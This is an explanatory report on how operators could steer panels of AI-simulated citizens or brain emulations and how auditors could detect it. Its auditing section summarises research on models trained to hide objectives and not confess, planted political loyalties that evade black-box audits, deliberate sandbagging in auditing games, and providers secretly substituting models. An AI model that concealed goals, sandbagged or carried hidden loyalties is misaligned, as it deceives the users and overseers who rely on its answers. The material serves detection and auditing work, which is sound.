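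Some of this came from direct instructions, because the avoidant chair's rules told it to prefer not operating. When the researchers described only the chair's temperament, without mentioning treatment, the autocratic chair kept 57 percent of its effect and the avoidant chair kept 76 percent. Decisions also looked more reliable under a biased chair. Without an assigned personality, three runs of the same case all agreed in half the cases, compared with 85 to 90 percent under the autocratic and avoidant chairs. An operator could advertise that consistency, although chance alone would produce about as much agreement when nearly every decision is the same.

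An AI moderator can shift a result without anyone intending it, and this has happened with real people. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities, some with the help of an AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly change how much the groups agreed, but groups whose facilitator summarised the discussion allocated 3.8 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups with no facilitator. This is one of the easier influences to check if the operator publishes the full discussion, because readers can compare the summary with what the participants said.

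If the model pulls speakers towards a particular answer, the pull adds up over successive rounds. But extra rounds do not always change much. In another of Reza's experiments, with a very small Llama model, average agreement rose only from 0.880 after three rounds to 0.892 after seven, on a scale where 1 means identical positions. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) found that longer discussions reduced performance on tasks with right answers.

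An operator can also influence the result by choosing when to stop the deliberation. Suppose support for a proposal is 48 percent after the first round, 52 after the second, 49 after the third and 47 after the fourth. An operator who stops at the first majority can report that the panel approved the proposal. The transcript of the two rounds would be complete and accurate, but readers could not know that the operator had not planned to stop there.

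Agents may also behave differently when they know a debate is ending. Bandaru and colleagues compared debates that ended with an announced closing statement with debates that ended with an ordinary round. With the announcement, simulated Republicans finished much further from their opening position and, on most topics, closer to the Democrats. This final shift was, on average, about twice as large as the distance they had moved by the middle rounds. Without the announcement, there was almost no such shift. The closing prompt also asked agents to reflect any changes in their opinions, which may have encouraged them to report some.

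### Counting the votes

Vote counting is the easiest of these steps for outsiders to check, because anyone can recount published votes under another rule. But a recount cannot remove the voting procedure's influence on the votes themselves. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), models voted for the best answer to benchmark questions. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8 percent of the time when models could see earlier votes and 54.1 percent when they could not.

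An operator may also ask a model to state what the group wants without saying how to combine its members' preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested this with two rules. In the first experiment, GPT's choices matched one of the rules 95.5 percent of the time, Qwen's 59.2 percent and Claude's 43.9 percent. When the researchers named the rule, all three models applied it correctly in every trial. If the operator leaves the rule out, the underlying model chooses it, and a reader who sees only "the panel concluded" cannot tell which rule was used.

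### Choosing which runs to publish

These choices combine into a large number of possible configurations. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much the results of simulated surveys depend on settings that a reasonable researcher might choose. The first study used 85 real people who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated each person under 252 configurations, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information and whether the questions were asked together or separately.

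Among the real people, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With GPT-3.5, changing only the randomness setting gave correlations of 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18. Some error is unavoidable with so few people, since even one half of the real sample poorly predicted the other. But configurations with randomness set to zero covered the same wide range, so random variation between runs probably does not explain the spread.

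The second study repeated a well-known simulation of American voters, using 500 respondents to a 2016 election survey and 66 configurations. Cummins calculated how strongly each pair of answers, such as church attendance and party, was associated among the real people and among the simulated ones. Thirteen configurations produced too little usable output to include. For the rest, the correlation between the real and simulated patterns, which measures how well the simulation reproduced the associations, ranged from r = .23 to r = .84, with a median of .58. A researcher could have called the method a success or a failure depending on the configuration.

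Cummins limits these conclusions to survey-style prompting. Simulated discussions involve different choices, and they add turn order, moderators and stopping rules to the list.

An operator can steer a panel without making a false statement by trying many configurations and choosing one after seeing the results. Suppose a ministry wants the panel to recommend at least 5 percent, and each defensible configuration has a 10 percent chance of producing that verdict. If 20 configurations are independent, the chance that none produces it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent. The table gives the chance of at least one success for other numbers of configurations.

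| Configurations tried | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 94% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99.7% |

Real configurations on one underlying model share its leanings, so they would not be independent, which usually lowers the chance. If all 20 always gave the same verdict, the chance would stay at 10 percent. The operator can compensate by trying more configurations, which takes little effort.

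The ministry can then publish the successful run in full. It can truthfully say that the panel had 100 members, that the interviews were real, that the briefing was balanced and that nobody edited the transcript. It could do all this in good faith. An operator who keeps adjusting the settings until the panel "works" will tend to stop when the answer looks sensible, which often means that it matches the operator's own view.

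Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how far such selection can go in *Large Language Model Hacking*, using models that label texts instead of imitating people. By choosing among 18 models and a few wordings of the prompt, a researcher could produce a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect. The researcher could also make a real effect appear to run in the opposite direction in 68 percent of cases. Baumann and colleagues add that nobody could reliably tell afterwards which analyses were honest.

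Picking the configuration that best matches real people's answers is fairer, but it can also fail. Cummins selected the best configuration using half of the 85 people, where its estimate was off by only 0.003. On the other half, it was off by 0.38. With the 500 voters, the chosen configuration's score fell only from 0.88 on the first half to 0.80 on the second. An operator would therefore need a good number of real answers to similar questions, which may not exist for a subject like distant generations.

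Cummins recommends listing the plausible configurations and showing how the result varies across them, ideally after publishing the plan. If the ministry had to show all 20 runs and 18 had rejected the 5 percent figure, readers would not mistake one of the other two for the panel's verdict.

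## Comparison with brain emulations

Each emulated citizen would answer from a copy of their own brain, so brain emulations would not need one language model to fill the gaps in every citizen's record. The operator would still control everything around that copy and could edit the copy itself. Some plans for making emulations affordable would also reintroduce a shared model.

### How an emulation would be made

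A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses this example to distinguish simulating a person from emulating one. Neither a diary nor the welder's two-hour interview contains nearly enough information to specify the person's brain.

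Making an emulation would take three steps:

1. Record the living brain. Electrodes or microscopes pick up the activity of individual neurons as their owner perceives, decides and acts.
2. Scan the brain after death. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or *connectome*.
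3. Build and calibrate a simulation. Modellers give each neuron an equation for how it responds to its inputs, then adjust the numbers in the equations until the simulated activity matches the recordings. They also connect the brain to a simulated or robotic body.

The recordings matter because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but little about how each one behaves. Without recordings, modellers have to infer the missing numbers from anatomy, which leaves many of them undetermined.

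### How far the work has got

The table shows how things stood in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues and two guides for general readers by Schons, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) and *Building Brains on a Computer*.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring diagram | What the models cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 50% | Complete | Basic movement |
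| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | 80% | Scanned, correction under way | Swimming in response to what it sees |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 1% | Complete | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1–2% | A cubic millimetre of cortex | Small pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Almost none | A cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly uncorrected | The whole brain, with guessed wiring |

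The human model comes from a 2024 experiment at Fudan University. The researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, but they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. Even so, the model ran 120 times slower than a living brain. To think a thousand times faster than people, it would have to run 120,000 times faster.

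In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, which then walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), this fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. An emulated citizen with the same limitation would not remember the morning's debate by the afternoon.

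Schons finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. Mapping brains is getting much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, and Schons now sees a way to map one in about five years for $100 million. Recording brain activity is harder to scale up. Schons warns in a guide that recording a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron may not happen until late this century, if at all.

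### The two systems part by part

Suppose that these problems have been solved, and that a government can choose between 100 simulated citizens and 100 complete emulations.

| | Simulated deliberators | Complete brain emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of answers the person never gave | The underlying model's default position | The person's own scanned brain |
| Effect of one change to the shared software | Can move every citizen towards the same view | May affect every citizen, but perhaps in different ways |
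| Changing one citizen | Edit a text | Find and alter the right connections in that brain |
| Inputs, speed, copying and resetting | Operator decides | Operator decides |
| Which copy's verdict counts | Operator decides | Operator decides |
| Comparison with the original person | Possible while the person lives | Only with answers recorded before the scan |
| Could the citizen be wronged? | Unclear | Probably, if the emulation is accurate |

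With either brain emulations or deliberators simulated by a language model, an operator who wants a high figure from the welder can save the welder's state, present an argument, and restore the saved state to try again if the argument fails. The welder will remember only the attempt that worked. The operator can also choose among finished runs equally well with both systems. With emulations, the operator could also run the most generous citizens ten times faster than the rest during a one-hour recess, so that they come back with ten hours of preparation.

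The systems differ most when the moderator asks about people who will live centuries from now. The simulated welder never mentioned them in his interview, so he falls back on the default position. The emulated welder works out an answer with his own brain, even if he has never thought about them before.

Mistakes in the scan could still distort that answer. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) cites a map of a fly larva's brain in which manual checks suggested that the reconstruction had missed some connections. Memories are thought to depend on connections, so such gaps could erase or alter a person's memories. The effects on the panel's average will tend to cancel out if each citizen loses different connections, but not if the software misses the same kind of connection in everybody and this shifts their views in the same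 way.

Complete emulations would also be harder to edit in bulk. In the earlier example, 60 citizens name 1 percent of national income and the rest name 5 or 20. To raise the median from 1 to 5 percent, an operator would have to change the minds of 11 of the 60. One round of fine-tuning might be enough to do this with a language model, but emulations could require a separate operation on each of the 11 brains, and nobody yet knows how to locate a person's view of future generations in their brain.

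Simulated deliberators are easier to test, however, because researchers can go back to the real person, as Park and colleagues did. A sufficiently detailed brain scan is possible only after death, so researchers could only have the emulation repeat tests the person took beforehand. Linssen and Koene list many candidate tests, from card sorting to questions about personal memories, but there is no standard set or agreed passing score. They also expect people's needs and goals to shift once those people exist as software. If the emulated welder became more generous, an inspector could not easily tell whether the cause was a poor scan, tampering or a real change of heart.

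### Stolen, copied and deceived emulations

Researchers were writing about the security of brain emulations well before language models could imitate people. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If operators can secure their computers, publishing the emulation software should make everyone safer, but if computers are hopelessly insecure, openness may be more dangerous. They tentatively favour openness.

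Someone who steals a copy of a brain emulation takes a person as well as a file, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compare this to kidnapping and human trafficking. Citing Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book forecasting an economy run by emulations, they warn that a single theft could destroy much of a state's wealth. They also point out that an attacker can experiment on an exact copy to find psychological weaknesses and perfect a method of persuasion, then use that method on every other copy of the same mind.

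Someone who stole a copy of one emulated citizen could test arguments on it in private until one worked, then have a speaker use that argument in the real session. Simulated deliberators may be even more vulnerable to this, because a persona record is a short text, many underlying models are available to anyone who pays, and an argument that exploits a weakness in the model could work on all 100 citizens.

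*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how copying could produce reliably loyal workers. An employer would test copies of an emulation in staged situations, inspect their software, and keep a version with the right motives. Every copy of that version would start out equally loyal, and deleting each one after a short time would stop its values from drifting. An employer might want this, but it would ruin a deliberation, where participants are supposed to be able to change their minds. An operator could use the same method to select simulated citizens who reliably reach the operator's preferred conclusion, and restart them before they reconsider.

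Copying can also help defenders. Shulman imagines rival countries enforcing a treaty through joint inspection teams, with emulations from each side working inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved versions of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. A copy of the welder saved before the debate could examine the welder's current beliefs and judge whether the reasons for them would have persuaded it. This works only if the attacker has not also altered the earlier copy.

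*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) combines many of these techniques in a story about Emma, an emulation averaged from thousands of brain scans. Her makers let her think she has escaped, watch what she does, then erase her memory and adjust her. They often return her to earlier, more productive states, a practice for which the paper cites Shulman, as well as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Her makers find that she does office work best when she believes she has just returned from a holiday, which is similar to an idea in Hanson's book. Whenever she has an unwanted thought, they make her feel stress or fear until she stops having it. They also shape her so that her values feel truly her own, and give her a strong aversion to reflecting on them.

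Emma's case is not a prediction, and her makers are trying to keep her from endangering humanity. But an emulated citizen treated this way could sincerely assure an inspector that nobody had influenced her. Someone who dislikes examining her own values would also be of little use in a long reflection.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, adopts a definition on which people are extremely vulnerable when they need something that only one party can provide and that party is free to withhold it. Brain emulations depend in this way on whoever runs their computers. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that anyone with access could erase or change them, or copy them without leaving a trace. More independent providers, or less freedom for each provider, would make emulations less vulnerable, so Chomanski prefers competing institutions to one central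 protector.

A government could apply this by having five companies host 20 citizens each. A dishonest host could then edit only a fifth of the panel. In the example above, that might still be enough, because about 12 of the host's 20 citizens would probably be among the 60 who name 1 percent, and changing 11 of them moves the median. Switching hosts might also be hard. Linssen and Koene warn of "operator lock-in" if an emulation's design is tied to one company's hardware. Spreading a simulated panel over five hosts would not reduce bias in the underlying model if all five ran the same one.

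### Would an emulated panel be harder to steer?

Emulation appeals partly because it would start from human values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) calls it software that would be human-aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains". But Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that the first emulations might be less like faithful copies of chosen people than like brain-damaged amnesiacs gradually altered to perform better.

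Human brains work in similar ways, so even accurate emulations would share features that an operator could exploit. In the 2010 paper, Shulman expects experimenters to alter emulation software to imitate drugs, surgery and genetic changes. Most alterations would probably do damage. Some of the useful ones would work only on the person used in the experiment, while others would carry over to unrelated emulations. How well a panel of emulations would resist steering depends on how often alterations carry over, which nobody can measure yet.

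A simulated drug would be less precise than fine-tuning. It might make all 100 citizens calmer or more agreeable, but it could hardly make them favour 5 percent of national income over 1 percent. An operator could get around this by also having a moderator keep proposing 5 percent.

The simulation software could also cause accidental shifts. It advances the brain in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene note that halving the step typically doubles the computing required, which gives operators a reason to use longer steps. If the steps are too long, neurons begin to fire together when they should not. A choice made to save computing could therefore disturb every citizen's thinking at once, although there is no particular reason to expect it to push them all towards the same policy.

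An inspector would probably find tampering harder to detect in an emulation than in a language model. A language model's weights normally stay the same during a discussion, so a changed file is a warning sign. An emulation that learns is always changing its own connections, so comparing its brain before and after the debate would show differences whether or not anyone had interfered. Researchers cannot yet generally interpret neural activity. Better tools might let inspectors do so, but would also let a dishonest operator see which arguments were starting to persuade the emulation.

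Complete emulations would protect well against a bias that enters every answer by accident, but much less well against a host determined to cheat, because the host controls everything the citizens see and can try again as often as it likes.

### Whether the deliberators could be wronged

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that sufficiently accurate emulations would be conscious. They add that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If they are right, resetting the emulated welder each time an argument fails would mistreat him as well as bias the result.

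Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers may wrong her, including deception, brainwashing, surveillance, confinement and destruction. Some of these overlap with methods an honest inspector would want to use, such as constant monitoring and staged tests. Repeating the deliberation to check the result would mean creating another 100 people, then keeping them running or deleting them. Asking for consent would help, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone can engineer a mind to agree.

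Copies also raise a problem for voting. If an operator added 21 copies of citizens who favour 20 percent, the panel's median would rise from 1 to 5 percent. The government could throw out duplicates of simulated citizens, but emulated copies might have a fair claim to be separate people. Excluding them could then be disenfranchisement, one of the ten wrongs on Bradley and Saad's list. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, society must either restrict their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote.

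It is much less clear whether anyone can wrong a simulated deliberator. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether current AI systems are conscious to any degree. They compare some cases to a contented digital actor playing a character in pain, where there may be no suffering unless the performance creates a character inside the actor's mind that really suffers. By that comparison, the welder's persona could be harmless even if the underlying model had interests. Bradley and Saad also apply their ten challenges to successors of today's language models, so the moral advantage of simulated deliberators may not last.

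### Emulations that share a model

The comparison so far has assumed complete scans and good recordings, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They recommend learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using the resulting model to infer how neurons behave in larger brains. Human emulations made this way would all depend on the same general model to estimate parameters that nobody had measured in the person being emulated.

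Cheaper approaches would rely on such a model even more. At the 2023 Foresight workshop, David Dalrymple mentioned using AI to fill in parameters, and Robert McIntyre suggested that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could learn the brain's structural language. Other participants proposed low-fidelity mouse uploads and a study of how to recover a network's function when a scan misses some information.

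Gwern Branwen, who also took part, sets out the idea most fully in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*. Developers would train one "foundation brain model" on every kind of data from as many brains as possible. To upload a particular person, they would give it whatever general information they had, such as brain imaging and personality tests, then scan the most informative regions of that person's brain until the budget ran out, leaving the model to fill in the rest. Branwen argues that this could work because human brains are built on the same principles, and the differences between people may amount to "a few megabytes of personal history". As the general model improved, each person would need less scanning.

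Researchers may be starting to work on general models of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that Stanford researchers plan to train one on data collected over five years, although some people doubt that it would be feasible or useful.

A panel of such hybrids would have much the same weakness as a panel of simulated deliberators. Suppose the general model has a weight of one fifth in each citizen's answer, and an operator retrains it so that its lean shifts by ten points. By the weighted average used earlier, the whole panel shifts by two points. Brains are not weighted averages, so the real effect could be smaller or larger, depending on which regions the model filled in. Branwen notes that personal identity survives large changes in most of the brain but is very sensitive to damage in a few areas, such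 as the prefrontal cortex.

The general model would at least learn from brains rather than internet text, so its default position would reflect the people who supplied the data. But somebody has to choose those people, and Emma's makers used high-functioning volunteers. If a real project did the same, its model of a typical brain might fit a retired welder badly.

Hybrids that rely on less scanning would be easier to test. If the personal data came only from brain imaging and questionnaires, the welder could stay alive and answer new questions, and his answers could be compared with the hybrid's. But the general model would then supply nearly everything else about him, much as a language model does now. With a detailed scan after his death, more of the emulation would come from his own brain, but he could not check its answers.

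## Auditing the model, its training data and the run

Access mostly determines what an outside auditor can learn about a panel. Some auditors can only ask the model questions, while others can examine its weights and training data or the records of the run.

| What somebody may have done | Questions only | Weights and training data | Records of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen or trained a model that leans one way on the panel's question | Usually reveal the lean, seldom its cause | Can reveal the lean and sometimes its cause | Reveal only which model ran |
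| Trained in a lean that appears only under certain conditions | Rarely reveal it, unless the auditor recreates the conditions | Sometimes reveal it | Do not reveal it |
| Left inconvenient recordings out of the training data | Reveal the effect at most | Reveal it, if the raw recordings survive | Do not reveal it |
| Swapped the model or added hidden instructions for the real run | Sometimes reveal it | Do not reveal it | Reveal it |
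| Run the panel many times and published one result | Do not reveal it | Do not reveal it | Reveal it only if the operator had to register every run |

### Questions only

The simplest test is to run the whole deliberation without persona records. Every speaker starts from the model's default position, and any change from it comes from the briefing, the moderator or the discussion. If the panels with and without the records both arrive at 8 percent, the interviews may have contributed very little.

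An empty panel can mislead, though, as GPT-6 Sol's persona-free answers on climate would have in Jang and colleagues' study. An auditor should therefore also run citizens with only an age, a sex and a job, and swap the interviews. Suppose the auditor replaces the welder's interview, which points to 2 percent, with one that points to 10 percent. If his answer rises by only four percentage points, the default position has a weight of about 0.5.

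Asking the model to describe its own politics is less useful. Models tend to call themselves centrists, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that their answers to individual political statements put them on the libertarian left.

Wording can also produce an apparent opinion. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. In English, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed the first option 52 percent of the time when it had to choose between two, 38 percent when asked whether it agreed with that option, and 8 percent when asked whether it disagreed, where "no" counted as endorsement.

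Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no", but the published counts are better described as a drop in endorsement of the first option. Every yes/no wording in English lowered that endorsement in all five models, even where endorsing the option required a "no". Some models do seem to prefer the word itself, though. When *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise, and then whether it was unwise or a mistake, some mostly answered "no" both times.

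Asking both versions of a question lets an auditor separate the two effects, at least roughly. If the shares answering "yes" are p for the original and q for the reverse, then:

*support for the proposal = (p + 1 − q) / 2*

*preference for the word "yes" = (p + q − 1) / 2*

Suppose 20 percent of the citizens say yes to "Should we set aside more for distant generations?" and 20 percent say yes to "Would setting aside more be a mistake?" The first result alone suggests 20 percent support for setting aside more, and the second alone suggests 80 percent. The formulas give 50 percent support and a 30-point preference for answering "no".

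A question is harder to reverse when it has more than two options. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reversed a question on gay marriage by asking simulated respondents which of three positions they disagreed with most. Someone who favours civil unions, the middle position, could reasonably choose either extreme. The panel's own question is easier to reverse, because a citizen who sets aside 5 percent of national income for distant generations should answer 95 percent when asked how much to leave for everything else.

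Swapping the names or groups in a request reveals unequal treatment that a single answer would not show. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each pair of answers, including its own, used similar framing, caveats and tone. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent for consistency, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 47.4 percent. The ranking held with other judges.

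Phan and colleagues tested models speaking as assistants, so their results apply most directly to the briefing writer and the moderator. An auditor could swap two speakers' party labels, leave their arguments unchanged, and see whether the moderator's summary changes. The auditor could also compare refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swapped the countries in legally equivalent conflicts, and in 22.3 percent of pairs one Qwen model rejected the premise for only one of the two countries.

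All these tests need enough answers. To compare how often two models agree with a proposal, the number of answers needed from each is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 50 percent agreement from 60 percent takes about 385 answers per model, while distinguishing it from 55 percent takes about 1,560. An auditor who tests 100 questions this way should expect about five false alarms if nothing has changed.

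The answers must also be independent, but a persona that says yes in one run will probably say yes in the next. Suppose 100 citizens answer ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between one citizen's answers. For judging how the model treats citizens in general, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to only 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182, independent ones. More repeats could not raise this above 200, so the auditor needs more citizens, or should give both models the same citizens and compare each pair of answers. The problem is worse after a debate, because the speakers have read each other's arguments.

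### Checking that the advertised model is the one answering

If the operator says it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes a statistical test that does this with an average of ten samples per prompt. Its median chance of detecting a distortion was 77.4 percent. An outsider has no trusted copy of a closed model and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones.

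A dishonest provider can evade such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several methods, including substituting another model on only some requests and evading benchmarks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test that detects partial substitution more reliably, but it too works only for open-weight models. Sending the panel's real prompts at unannounced times would also make an audit harder to recognise. If the operator has openly fine-tuned the model, its answers should differ from those of the public release, so a mismatch is no longer evidence of substitution.

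An auditor can detect a trained-in political lean by questioning the model, if the auditor knows which subjects to ask about. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Llama model on a mixture of answers from Claude and from DeepSeek-R1, which avoids subjects sensitive in China. The model's answers on sensitive subjects moved further from the consensus of other models as DeepSeek's share of the mixture increased.

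Narrower changes are much harder to find this way. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that fixed sets of questions exposed a planted loyalty to a politician only when the auditors already knew which politician it favoured. They found that screening the training data worked better. In some theoretical cases, no efficient test of a model's behaviour can find a planted change.

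### Weights and training data

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams search for it. The model had learned 52 false claims about what the automated graders used in AI training reward, such as chocolate in recipes where it does not belong. Further training had taught it to conceal its objective. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Four teams are too few to settle how much the access mattered, but the result is what one would expect if it mattered a lot.

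Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version and made ten guesses. When it could only chat with the version, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58 percent. This tool had another model write many fragments of text for the tested version to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read a version's internal activity helped less.

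Three of the 14 behaviours resembled political or moral leanings:

- a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions
- scepticism towards AI regulation when specific laws came up
- concern for animals so strong that the model withheld information from users who might harm them

Ordinary chat revealed the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, because the concern showed in everyday answers. In one group of models, chat revealed the scepticism about regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, while the best tools revealed it in 15. A bias about distant generations would probably also be hard to find through ordinary chat, since it might appear only when somebody raises the subject.

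A panel's auditor knows the panel's question and can ask it hundreds of times, which is an advantage over these investigators, who did not know what they were looking for. The advantage is smaller under a plan like Leike's, which has too many small questions for anyone to check each one.

Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The average across the tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. The hardest group had learned from example conversations rather than documents describing the behaviour, and had received the stronger training against confessing. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a better one might do better on both groups.

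Audits can also produce false accusations. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to identify which of five models deliberately underperformed on tests, a trait unrelated to politics. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' internals, the team had classified one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three models that were not underperforming on purpose. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The opposing team had given the three models odd habits to make them look suspicious, but an honest operator's model may have odd habits too.

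Auditors do much better when they can compare a model with the version from before fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed ordinary web text to both versions, subtracted the internal activity of one from that of the other over the first few words, and translated the difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, those words were about cooking, even though the web text was unrelated. An AI investigator used these results to work out what each of 33 models had been taught.

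Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, instead attached a small add-on to the original model and trained the add-on to imitate the suspect model. Because the add-on has little capacity, it mostly picks up the strongest difference between the two models and exaggerates it, so a hidden preference starts to appear in ordinary answers. They ran 30 automated audits before and after this step.

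| Planted trait | Success with questions only | Success after comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false facts, in 33 models (Minder and colleagues) | 39% of models | 91% of models |
| Liking for owls (Talaei and colleagues) | 37% of audits | 70% of audits |
| Liking for Fanta (Talaei and colleagues) | 33% of audits | 100% of audits |

The 91 percent figure refers to naming the broad subject of the training, but the investigator recovered most of the details for only 30 percent of models. None of these traits was a political opinion, though one of the false facts concerned abortion in Kansas.

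The traces fade if the operator mixes unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that their investigator failed when there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores the model gave to every possible next word before and after fine-tuning, and counted which words fine-tuning had boosted most often. This method still worked with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. On a public copy of Marks and colleagues' model, it picked out words related to at least a third of the 52 planted claims.

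The choice of test text mattered, since Spanish and multilingual text brought out a claim about colour words in Spanish answers. An auditor of the panel should therefore test the model on speeches about debt, climate and grandchildren as well as random web pages.

These comparisons work well for checking an operator's fine-tuning of an open model, because the original is public. They are much less useful for checking a developer's own post-training, because developers seldom release the earlier version. Minder and colleagues also found that the kind of broad training that produces a chat assistant left almost no readable trace. Comparing unrelated models can reveal leanings nobody planted. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken used this approach to find alignment to the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and American exceptionalism in Llama.

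Some steering leaves plain evidence in the data. If an operator drops some of the recorded speeches, an auditor who has both the training data and the raw recordings can list what is missing and ask why. Screening the remaining speeches for harmful text would not reveal the omission. The comparison works only if the operator keeps the recordings and the auditor has some proof that they are complete.

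### Records of the run

The usual way to prove that a file hasn't changed is with a *hash*, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one letter gives a completely different hash. Before the panel meets, the operator can publish hashes of the model, the interviews, the briefing, the code and the voting rule. An auditor who later receives the files confidentially can recompute the hashes and compare them with the published ones, so the interviews never have to become public. The operator needs to add random characters to a short file before hashing it, or an outsider could guess its contents by trying likely versions.

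A *signed log* does the same for the discussion. The system records every prompt, speech and vote in an entry that includes the hash of the previous one, and the operator signs each entry with a private key. Removing a speech later breaks the chain of hashes. But an operator could keep twenty intact logs and publish only one, so it should have to register each run with a third party beforehand. Even then, the auditor cannot see practice runs on an unregistered computer.

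With *attested hardware*, a chip computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. An auditor can then confirm remotely that the published code ran, as long as the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has extracted the key.

The auditor can also repeat the computation. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. With the same model, prompt and random seed, a second computer should produce the same speech, though small rounding differences between machines sometimes change a word. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to check a provider's output against that of a trusted copy of the model despite these differences. Checking a random sample of answers is enough to expose a systematic change.

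Some methods compare records of the model's internal activity instead of its words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could write the speech itself, run it through the model afterwards and record activity that matches. Checking each word against a seed agreed in advance is stricter, because an invented speech would contain words the model would not have picked with that seed. Without advance agreement, the operator could try many seeds and keep the most convenient discussion.

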